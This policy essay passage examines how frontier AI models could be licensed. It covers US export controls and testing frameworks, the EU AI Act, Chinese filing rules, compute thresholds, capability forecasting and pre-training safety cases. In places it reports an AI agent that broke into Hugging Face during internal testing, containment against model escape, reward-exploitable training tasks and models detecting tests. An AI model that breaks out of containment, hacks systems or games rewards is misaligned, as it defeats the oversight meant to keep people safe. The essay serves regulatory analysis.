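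On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The release passed a permission gate only if OpenAI had to wait for the government to approve the list, since sharing it would be just a notification. Axios adds that OpenAI expected it might need to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

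OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. But it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", since the process kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It also judged that GPT-5.6 fell below the "critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration was not suddenly becoming more heavy-handed.

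On 7 July, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. (ONR's review of the first concrete at Hinkley Point C took about three months.) Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and said that OpenAI had made many changes along the way.

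### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would meet the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

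The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained so in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know by then: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

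The government's main civilian testing centre has also become harder to follow. It is a small division of the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which draws on Associated Press reporting, the centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extraordinarily strong.

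In the autumn the administration turned to self-regulation. On 29 September several large technology companies signed a White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams check the monitoring, outside auditors check both, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and makes sure problems are fixed. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

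The signatories later accepted dates for some of this. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord covers training, which the June order barely does. But the auditors work for the company, and none of the four layers requires a training run or release to wait for anyone outside the company.

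### Why critics call this licensing

The administration describes its testing framework as voluntary, and on paper it is. Critics who agree on little else think the description is misleading.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It argues that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, and that every later developer will know it too, so the government wouldn't need to order anyone to take part. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto, involuntary system of prior approval. Its main complaint is that nobody knows the requirements, including the administration, which does not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses a similar label in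 the title of *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

Some critics want licensing or something close to it. Transformer, an AI policy publication, says dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts only after release. In its statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, but said this was not such a process. It also warned that if every narrow way around a safeguard justified a recall, all new frontier releases would essentially stop.

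The case for the label is good but incomplete. Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and one of Axios' sources said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable 5 went offline. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway. But Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model, and OpenAI held back its broad release until the approval came. In practice that is a permission gate, even if the company could lawfully have released the model without approval. The export controls on Anthropic, by contrast, were compulsory from the start.

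### European duties without prior approval

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

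The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and the Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing well ahead, the notice should often arrive before training has finished. The developer may continue training without waiting for a reply. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply, but this does not block the model.

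Developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, they must also evaluate it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, normally by the time they release the model. This is closer to a safety case, but the AI Office does not have to accept the report before the model is released.

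If something looks wrong, the Commission can demand more information, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers, but the Commission still has to find the fault first, as under ordinary product law. The information that developers must hand over should help it know where to look.

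### Chinese filing before a public launch

China's main rules apply to services rather than models. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service, such as a chatbot open to everyone, has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing.

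A provider with its own model goes through the full filing. An application that calls a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and 105 applications registered during that year. It publishes the filings, and an application must show users the name and filing number of the model it uses.

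China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document in 2024 that sets out the required evidence in unusual detail. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. When the service is tested on a random sample of 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, so a provider cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse everything. The listed risks start with content that violates "core socialist values" and also include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of other people's rights. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer systems.

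The legal texts do not fully settle whether this counts as prior approval. Chinese law distinguishes a filing from an administrative licence, and the 2022 rules on algorithms let a provider file up to ten working days after its service begins. However, security-assessment rules from 2018 require the provider to submit its report before launch. The authorities can decline to complete a filing if the documents are inadequate, and they can order a service that breaks the Measures to suspend operation. A company that wants to avoid that risk will wait until its filing is complete before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public.

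### Comparison with a working gate

At each gate for Hinkley Point C, the regulator had a defined thing to assess, evidence suited to that stage of the project, and the power to refuse permission. No current arrangement for AI provides all three for the dangers that most worry people who propose licensing.

| Arrangement | Defined object | Evidence matched to the stage | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
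| US testing framework | "Covered frontier models", above a classified threshold | Tests of cyber ability before early release; no published pass mark | None in the order |
| US export controls of June 2026 | Two named models | No published test; a reported bypass after launch | Yes, over access by foreign nationals |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Notice during development; evaluation and documentation by release | Not before release; restriction, withdrawal or recall afterwards |
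| Chinese filing | Services open to the public in mainland China | Tests of answers and training data before launch | In practice, yes |

The American government's tests of AI models carry no enforcement power, and it can restrict access to a model without testing it. That power to restrict access is also poorly matched to the danger. The directive of 12 June left Americans free to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. According to Mondaq, the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Next time, a developer might be able to obey the same order and keep serving Americans, some of whom could also misuse the model.

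The Commission is in nearly the opposite position. It has a published threshold and a legal right to the evidence, but it lacks the power to make a company wait. Giving it that power would be a smaller change than building a licensing system from nothing, because developers already owe it most of the documents a licensing authority would ask for.

China's filing requirement is the closest to a gate, and its tests show that a regulator can set numerical pass marks for a language model. Such tests are much harder to write for the ability to design a weapon or evade human control, because nobody can list the right answers in advance. In all three places, a developer can still train a frontier model and let its own staff use it without prior approval from any authority.

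## Which training runs and models would need permission?

A licensing law has to define what needs a licence. This is easy for nuclear power, because a reactor stays on one site under one operator and remains recognisably the same for decades. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that regulators would find anything as clearly defined in frontier AI. They compare it with medicines. The American drug regulator approves a particular molecule, and the law helped to make clear what was being regulated by defining categories such as the "new molecular entity".

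A model is harder to define because people keep changing it after the first large training run. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a smaller set of examples, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Either can change how dangerous the model is, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. If a second company trains a model with the same design and data as an approved one, however, the regulator might not want to treat it as new.

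This also makes evidence harder to collect. A drug regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule, but products built on one AI model may differ so much that an accident with one is weak evidence about the others.

A law could avoid some of this by licensing an activity instead of a product. Carpenter and Ezell mention large training runs, certain later modifications, and the operation of large data centres. But the law would still need a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a run, a model or a company under the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, considers triggers based on the developer's size, the resources used to build the model, the model's measured abilities, and its effect on the public. Since nobody can measure a model's abilities or count its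 users before it exists, a rule requiring permission before training has to rely mostly on facts about the company and its planned spending or computing.

### The lines in current laws and bills

Most existing triggers lead to duties to report or publish, but a licensing law could borrow them.

| Law or bill | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or designation by the Commission | Duties on evaluation, risk and security |
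| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety plans and reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two lines | Similar duties, plus a filing with the state |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | At least 10²⁵ operations | A pause, then approvals |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of computing, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | Ability to shut the system down |
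| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber ability | Voluntary government testing |

Compute is the most common trigger. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on others' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

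One requirement in the New York law looks a little like a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees.

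Revenue tests are meant to spare small companies, but they are a poor guide to danger because a small company can build a powerful model. The California report gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as its example. A well-funded start-up could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations before it had much revenue. California and New York would still apply their lighter duties to it, but a licensing law with a revenue test would exempt it.

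The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would be an especially bad model for requiring permission before training or release. It would apply only if a company already offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, no new model could meet that test before release. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar breach.

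A spending threshold would cover a company sooner than a revenue threshold. New York's original law used a similar test, defining a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced that with the revenue test. A broader count of research spending would also include failed runs and small experiments, but it would shift regulation from the model towards the company.

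A capability trigger is closest to what regulators worry about. If they worry about cyberattacks, the law can cover models that are good at cyberattacks, whatever the models cost. But people have to agree on the test, and under Executive Order 14409 the threshold is secret. These problems are manageable when requiring permission for release, but before the first large training run there is no model to test.

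### How a fixed compute line ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so they need less computing to reach the same capability. If the requirement today is C₀ and falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the same ability will need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. If it falls sixfold each year, the ability will need about 4.6 × 10²³. Both figures are below the European and Californian thresholds.

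| Yearly fall | Needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Published estimates cover this whole range. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Anson Ho guesses tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

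The sixfold figure has a worked derivation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and assumes that

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The average *k* across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The factor is four using the Llama 2 models alone and twenty using the Llama 3.1 models alone, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of fifty.

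Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI measures the least compute any model has yet needed to reach each capability level, whatever methods its developer used. MIRI's measure is better for setting a threshold, because a model's abilities are just as dangerous if they come from good data. But its sixtyfold figure is less reliable because it depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

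Some evidence also suggests that small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain depends on the scale of training. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds for frontier models, a fixed threshold would become outdated more slowly than the table implies, because developers below it would save less compute. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

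I would not base a law on any single rate here, and neither would Ho, but even a threefold rate is fast compared with legislation.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, and it misses models trained with less compute that have the ability that worried legislators.

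Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. It has to rise if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced developers. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it must fall, which is right if the law is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. A threshold set in dollars rises in FLOP without an amendment, because $100 million buys a larger training run as computing gets cheaper.

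### What a compute line misses

Even an up-to-date compute threshold would leave gaps. Long post-training is the easiest to close, because a law can count that compute toward the threshold, as California's does. But it still complicates a requirement to get permission before training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, having focused on post-training a smaller model. A developer could start a run below the threshold and cross it months later in post-training. The law would then have to cover the total compute the developer intends to use, or stop the work when it crosses the threshold.

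The computation a model uses to answer is harder to count. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods, though the figures are illustrative rather than measured. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training and answering compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. Under such a measure, a model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, because users can choose how much computation to use for an answer.

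Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example cited by Ho, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. New York's original law separately covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended definition, as Morrison Foerster describes it, relies on the 10²⁶ threshold. A regulator could add the computing used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total, but a company that had trained on a rival's outputs would then have to report a figure that only the rival knew.

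The last gap is fine-tuning by people other than the developer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest equipment can train it further, typically with less than 1% of the original computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is under 10²⁴. California's law counts the original run towards the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the law's threshold themselves. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would therefore seem not to be covered. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that his bill would not affect open-weight models either, according to his office.

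### Lines in older industries, and lines that move

Regulators of hazardous industries also use simple quantities to decide who needs permission or closer supervision. European rules on major chemical accidents apply to a site according to how many tonnes of each listed substance it holds. The California report cites the US Clean Air Act, under which a plant needs a permit if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 250 tons if its type of plant is not on a special list. These thresholds are crude too, but a tonne of chlorine will be as poisonous in ten years as it is now, whereas the danger from 10²⁶ FLOP of training depends on what developers have learned in the meantime.

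The phrase "could emit" is useful because it lets a regulator judge a plant by its capacity. S. 5616, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress, took a similar approach to AI by defining a covered data centre as one whose machines could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a site would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Capacity is easier to establish than the contents of a training run, but a capacity test also covers data centres that never train a frontier model.

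Several laws and bills provide for changes to their thresholds or definitions. The European Commission can change the FLOP threshold by a delegated act, without a full new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold, and when doing so can consider the model's test results, its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the act's definitions every year. In California, a state department must recommend changes annually from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

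That last requirement conflicts with quick changes. A company that has planned a run just below the threshold and reserved the computing for it can fairly complain if the regulator lowers the threshold a week before the start. Applying each new figure only to runs that begin after a notice period would prevent this, though the threshold would stay out of date a little longer. Lowering it repeatedly also brings in smaller companies, and eventually the method fails. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. No regulator could find and license every run at that scale.

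Until then, compute is probably the best trigger for a gate before training, mainly because the alternatives are worse. The California report would use it only as a first filter, to identify developers who deserve closer scrutiny. This suits a licensing system if the regulator can quickly approve large runs that pose little danger and designate smaller runs that pose serious danger. At the later gates there is a model to test, so the regulator can use measured capability instead, including for distilled and fine-tuned models that used far less compute than the threshold.

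## What can a developer show before training starts?

Before its first large run, a company has to support its application without a model to test. Belfield suggests the application should include evidence of the model's expected abilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. The company can give a regulator good evidence about its security and test plans because it controls them, but it can only forecast the model's abilities.

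### How nuclear applicants argue for an unbuilt plant

A nuclear applicant also has to describe something that doesn't exist yet, in a preliminary safety report (ONR calls it a pre-construction safety report). The applicant can still say a lot, because physicists have measured how uranium splits, how water carries heat away and how steel ages under radiation. Engineers build computer models from these measurements and check them against experiments. They can also calculate how much radioactive material the core will hold, which limits how much could escape.

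The applicant then lists the accidents the design must withstand, called design-basis accidents. One is a complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The applicant assumes that a piece of safety equipment also fails, and calculates whether the remaining equipment is enough. American rules set a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes around the fuel after such a break, because hotter tubes could turn brittle and react quickly with steam. Under one approved method, the applicant must assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for small instrument errors.

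Margins like these cover errors that engineers know they might make, but they help much less when the designers have misjudged the hazard itself. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami was far higher than the plant's defences were built to withstand.

Regulators ask for more evidence when a reactor is the first of its kind. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an applicant whose design differs significantly from older water-cooled reactors must either demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests or experience, or provide results from a prototype. The commission can put extra conditions on the prototype's site, safety features and operation during the tests. It can also permit construction while research on some features is unfinished, if the applicant identifies the open questions, has a research programme to answer them, and gives reasonable assurance that they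 will be answered before construction ends.

A regulator can grant permission under uncertainty, as nuclear regulators do. A reactor designer might not know how well a new valve will work at a certain pressure, but can identify that as the open question. An AI developer may be unable to do the same, because a model's most dangerous skill could be one that nobody has thought to test for.

### What scaling laws predict

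Developers can forecast one property of a model well, which is how accurately it will predict text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, or prediction error. If a model assigns probability *p* to the fragment of text that comes next, its error on that fragment is −ln *p*. A probability of 40% gives an error of about 0.92, and a perfect prediction gives zero. Engineers average this error over a large body of text that the model has not seen in training.

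The average falls in a regular way as training runs grow. This regularity is called a scaling law, and a simple version is

L(C) = E + A ÷ Cᵇ

where *L* is the error, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The developer trains a series of small models, fits *E*, *A* and *b* to their results, and extends the curve to the planned run. If *b* were 0.05, for example, a hundred times more compute would remove about a fifth of the error above *E*.

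OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of predicting a large model's error from smaller models. Shortly after training began, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

But a developer can't tell from a forecast of error what the model will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal error figures and proposed that all developers track the same measure. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the error, and its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss.) Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level of error.

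| Error on OpenAI's main test set | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of step-by-step written reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (future models) | Further new abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more of them in the next range but does not know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. An applicant who wrote this in a preliminary nuclear safety report would probably not get permission to start construction.

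One reason for the gap is that the error is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect only a tiny part of it. Another is that skills can have thresholds. Researchers trained more than 30 language models on the same data and found that a model's error predicted its scores on other tasks well, regardless of size. On some tasks, though, the models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain level. If a developer's small models are all above that level, their scores show no trend that the developer could use to predict a larger model's score.

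Researchers disagree about how sudden these jumps are. Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes research suggesting that many of them develop gradually and look sudden because of how people measure them. This could happen, for example, when a task takes ten steps and the model must get them all right. As its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

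A developer who measures the steps of a task separately might therefore predict the skill before a model has it. This gives regulators a good reason to ask for finer measurements than pass or fail. But the method works only if someone has already identified the task and its steps, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks will still care most about whether the whole attack works.

Post-training makes a model's abilities even harder to predict from its pre-training error. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar errors on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and to models that reason before they answer. A forecast of GPT-5.2's abilities based only on its pre-training error would have put them close to GPT-4's.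 The graph may be imperfect, since OpenAI used little test text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into fragments.

### Forecasts of particular skills

Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a "ladder" of small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the larger models. The researchers first predicted the larger models' error on each task, then converted that into a score. Their predictions for both models were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

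Those were ordinary academic tests, and the targets were small by frontier standards. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed a broader set of existing data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. GPT-4 was an earlier example of this unpredictability. OpenAI had predicted its score on a set of programming exercises fairly well, but GPT-4 reversed the trend on a reasoning task where larger models had been getting worse.

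*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, covers abilities closer to those that a licensing authority would worry about. The researchers tested six forecasting methods on 38 past models, then used one to predict how well AI agents would do at software engineering, hacking challenges and AI research. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best published score by then was about 81%, so the forecast was slightly too high. The researchers had warned that it might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

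An error of six points is respectable. But the method starts from a model's release date, so it forecasts the state of the industry and can't distinguish one company's planned run from another's. It would be most useful to a regulator for checking an applicant who forecasts suspiciously little progress.

These results suggest that a developer can often predict a useful range of scores on a known test, especially when the new model resembles its predecessors. The range should be much wider when the run uses a new training method. The developer cannot give a range for abilities that no test measures.

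### What the application could prove

A pre-training safety case therefore has to rest mainly on the developer's precautions. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats a full safety case as a goal, and doubts that one can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

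The proposed guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would check training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit to earn rewards, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and watch for signs that a model can detect when it is being tested.

The precautions that matter depend on the kind of training. Theft is the main danger while the model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning the model may write code and use tools, so the developer must also contain it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside restricted software environments on separate virtual machines, and uses its strongest models to look for ways to escape. OpenAI relies more on isolation during training than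 later because it is less certain during training how the model will behave.

A regulator could inspect most of these arrangements before the run, but some questions would stay open.

| Part of the application | What the developer can show beforehand | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Results of break-in attempts by skilled testers | Whether the finished model will attract stronger thieves |
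| Containment | Failed escape attempts by the best existing models | Whether a more capable model would get out |
| Test plan | Which tests, when, and who will run them | Skills that no test covers |
| Stopping rules | Who can stop the run, and a drill proving that they can | Whether the warning will come in time |
| Staffing | Enough qualified people on duty, with authority to act | How they will behave under commercial pressure |
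| Safeguards | Trials on earlier models | Whether they will work on the new one |
| Abilities | A forecast range, with the record of past forecasts | The actual abilities |

It helps to ask about security before training starts. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, whose third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. No AI company met that level when he wrote in September 2024. A developer two levels short of the security it needs can't close the gap in the week when a saved model turns out to be worth stealing.

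Containment also takes time to build. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to move its training and testing to better-protected systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the move required substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still paused in mid-August. If OpenAI had needed approval before training, it would have had to do at least some of this work first.

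The developer cannot honestly offer a probability of disaster for the finished model. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety objective for a deployed system is a yearly chance of less than one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They sketch an argument that the system meets this objective because the model is too weak to cause such harm. Before training, that argument works only for a run well within past experience, and developers of frontier models are usually trying to go beyond it.

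A developer can narrow the uncertainty by starting with a smaller model. *AI Regulation*, Avin's flow chart for governing advanced models, has the regulator sort projects by their expected abilities. A developer would need permission for a high-risk model, and would then have to train a "minimal viable model", similar to the nuclear prototype, and have outsiders test it before making a larger one. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to check its safeguards. A small model can reveal faulty training tasks and weak monitoring, but it may not show skills that appear only at larger scale.

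### A worked application

Suppose a developer is planning a training run, and its current best model completes 30% of a set of simulated network break-ins without help. The developer trains a series of smaller models of increasing size, with some post-training, and forecasts that the new model will complete 45%. It puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between 35% and 60%.

The regulator checks the developer's earlier forecasts and finds that the worst was ten points too low. It adds ten points to the top of the forecast range and sets a planning ceiling of 70%. The developer must have the security, containment and staff needed for a model that scores 70%, even though it expects a score of 45%. If any version scores above 70%, the developer must stop training, lock down the weights and apply again. It must also stop if it finds a serious danger that the application did not mention.

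The ceiling serves as the design-basis accident, and choosing it is the hardest step. If the forecast range is symmetrical, the model has a 10% chance of scoring above 60%. If a regulator set every ceiling at the top of such a range, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one breach in ten independent runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The regulator might prefer a ceiling with only a 1% chance of breach, but it would struggle to check that figure. Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each. At ten runs a year, it would take about a decade to reach a hundred runs, in which a 1% chance would produce one breach on average. Until then, the 1% estimate would rest largely on judgement.

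Prediction error could provide a second limit that is easier to forecast. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, adds that permission to pass the first limit should depend on how well people can monitor the model. A licence could set the lowest error that the run may reach, and the developer could predict fairly accurately before starting whether its plan would comply.

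Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in the measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026): companies' data differ, the error isn't directly linked to tasks, and step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering the error. A regulator could partly address the first problem by keeping its own secret test text and measuring error per character. It would still need the ceiling on break-ins, because post-training could raise the break-in score greatly without changing the pre-training error.

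### Would the gate become paperwork?

If nobody can say what a model will do, a sceptic might expect companies to submit long, confident documents that officials have no grounds to reject. Approval would become routine, and the public would believe that someone had checked the model. Buhl and colleagues note that critics already say safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. For example, a regulator could easily have approved a well-written containment plan in the spring before the July break-in, which OpenAI now says showed that developers should not rely on isolation alone.

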